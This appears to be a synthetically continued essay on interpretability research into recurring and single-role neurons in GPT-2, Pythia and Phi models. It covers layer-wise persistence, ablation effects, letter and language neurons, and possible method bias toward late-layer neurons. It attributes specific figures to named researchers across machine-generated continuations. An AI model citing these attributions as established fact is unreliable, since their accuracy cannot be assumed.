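More than 80% of recurring neurons still met the cutoff at the next measurement, and more than 90% did in the last two of the twelve layers. Persistence was lowest in layers 2 to 5 and higher at both ends of the model. The last layers should be stable if output roles stay the same throughout training, but the first layers, which are farthest from the output, are also fairly stable.

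Nandan and colleagues also set the activations of recurring neurons to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons, which they report had minimal effect. If that were literally true, GPT-2 Small would work almost normally without about 94% of its neurons. This is hard to believe, because deleting one layer of a GPT-2 or Pythia model can reduce its accuracy by more than a quarter. They may have zeroed fewer neurons in the comparison than their description implies.

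The damage was by far the largest in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so an error there can grow, while an error in the last layer affects only one set of logits. The result therefore need not count against the idea that a direct effect on the output makes a neuron special. It measures how much a model relies on its recurring neurons in each layer, not whether those neurons have one role or several.

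### Dedicated neurons far from the output

The most common recurring neurons in GPT-2 Medium respond to a single word or part of a word, and they are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it, and Gurnee and colleagues found recurring neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. These neurons have no especially direct route to the output, since more than 20 later layers can still change their effect.

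Early and late neurons are both close to the vocabulary. All five models read and predict the same tokens, so it is useful for all of them to track the same letters in early layers and the same sets of next tokens in late layers. In the middle layers, each model can represent information in its own way. Closeness to the vocabulary could therefore explain why neurons recur across models in the early and late layers, even if a direct effect on the output does not favour dedicated neurons.

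Some neurons in the middle layers also appear to be dedicated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested whether classifiers that could read only one or a few neurons could detect properties of the input in seven Pythia models. It found neurons that respond to French, patent documents and the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on it only in Go code.

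When the researchers set the French neuron in their smallest model to zero, the loss on French text rose by an average of 8%, while the loss on other text nearly stayed the same. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The researchers suggest that context features get their own neurons because they are important enough to warrant them and may not be mutually exclusive, but neither reason requires the neurons to affect the output directly.

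They also caution that proving a neuron has only one role is hard, because a second role might be too rare to show up in a sample of text. This is less of a problem for a last-layer neuron's output. A positive activation of a year neuron always raises the same tokens, whatever triggered it, so the weights show its whole direct effect.

### Does the method favour finding them near the output?

That visibility also makes it hard to know how unusual late neurons are. Standard weight-based searches can identify a dedicated neuron only if its role shows up in the vocabulary. The French and Go neurons might look like noise in such a search, because later layers have to process their output. These searches would find more clear roles towards the end of a model even if dedicated neurons were equally common in every layer.

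Within the last layer, the same searches are more likely to find roles that involve only a few tokens. A neuron could be dedicated to making text slightly more formal by changing thousands of logits a little. Its kurtosis would be low, and it might not match any of the automated tests.

The method can't account for the whole pattern, though. Gurnee and colleagues chose their recurring neurons by activation, and these neurons had higher kurtosis than others in the same layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders didn't use the vocabulary either, and their features matched single neurons much more often in late layers than in early ones. Both results suggest that late neurons are more natural units, at least when they fire strongly, but neither shows that the direct effect on the output is the reason.

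Most late neurons also remain unexplained. Even in the Phi models, where Lad and colleagues found the most prediction and suppression neurons, at least 60% of the neurons in a layer are neither. In GPT-2, the figure is more than 90%. All the neurons in a model's last layer affect the output directly, so directness alone can't determine which neurons get a clear role. Frequency, importance and competition between plausible tokens might determine this, but researchers haven't measured them for the unexplained neurons.

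No experiment seems to have varied how directly a role affects the output while keeping its frequency and importance the same. The closest evidence comes from the looped models studied by Blayney and colleagues, where prediction and suppression neurons mostly sit in the layers that run last, or inside the repeated block when nothing follows it. But these models also differ in how their developers trained them, and the counts show where neurons with clear token sets are without showing whether those neurons have other roles. Blayney and colleagues also trained small looped models of their own, each in under 12 hours on one GPU, so a controlled comparison at that scale would take little compute.
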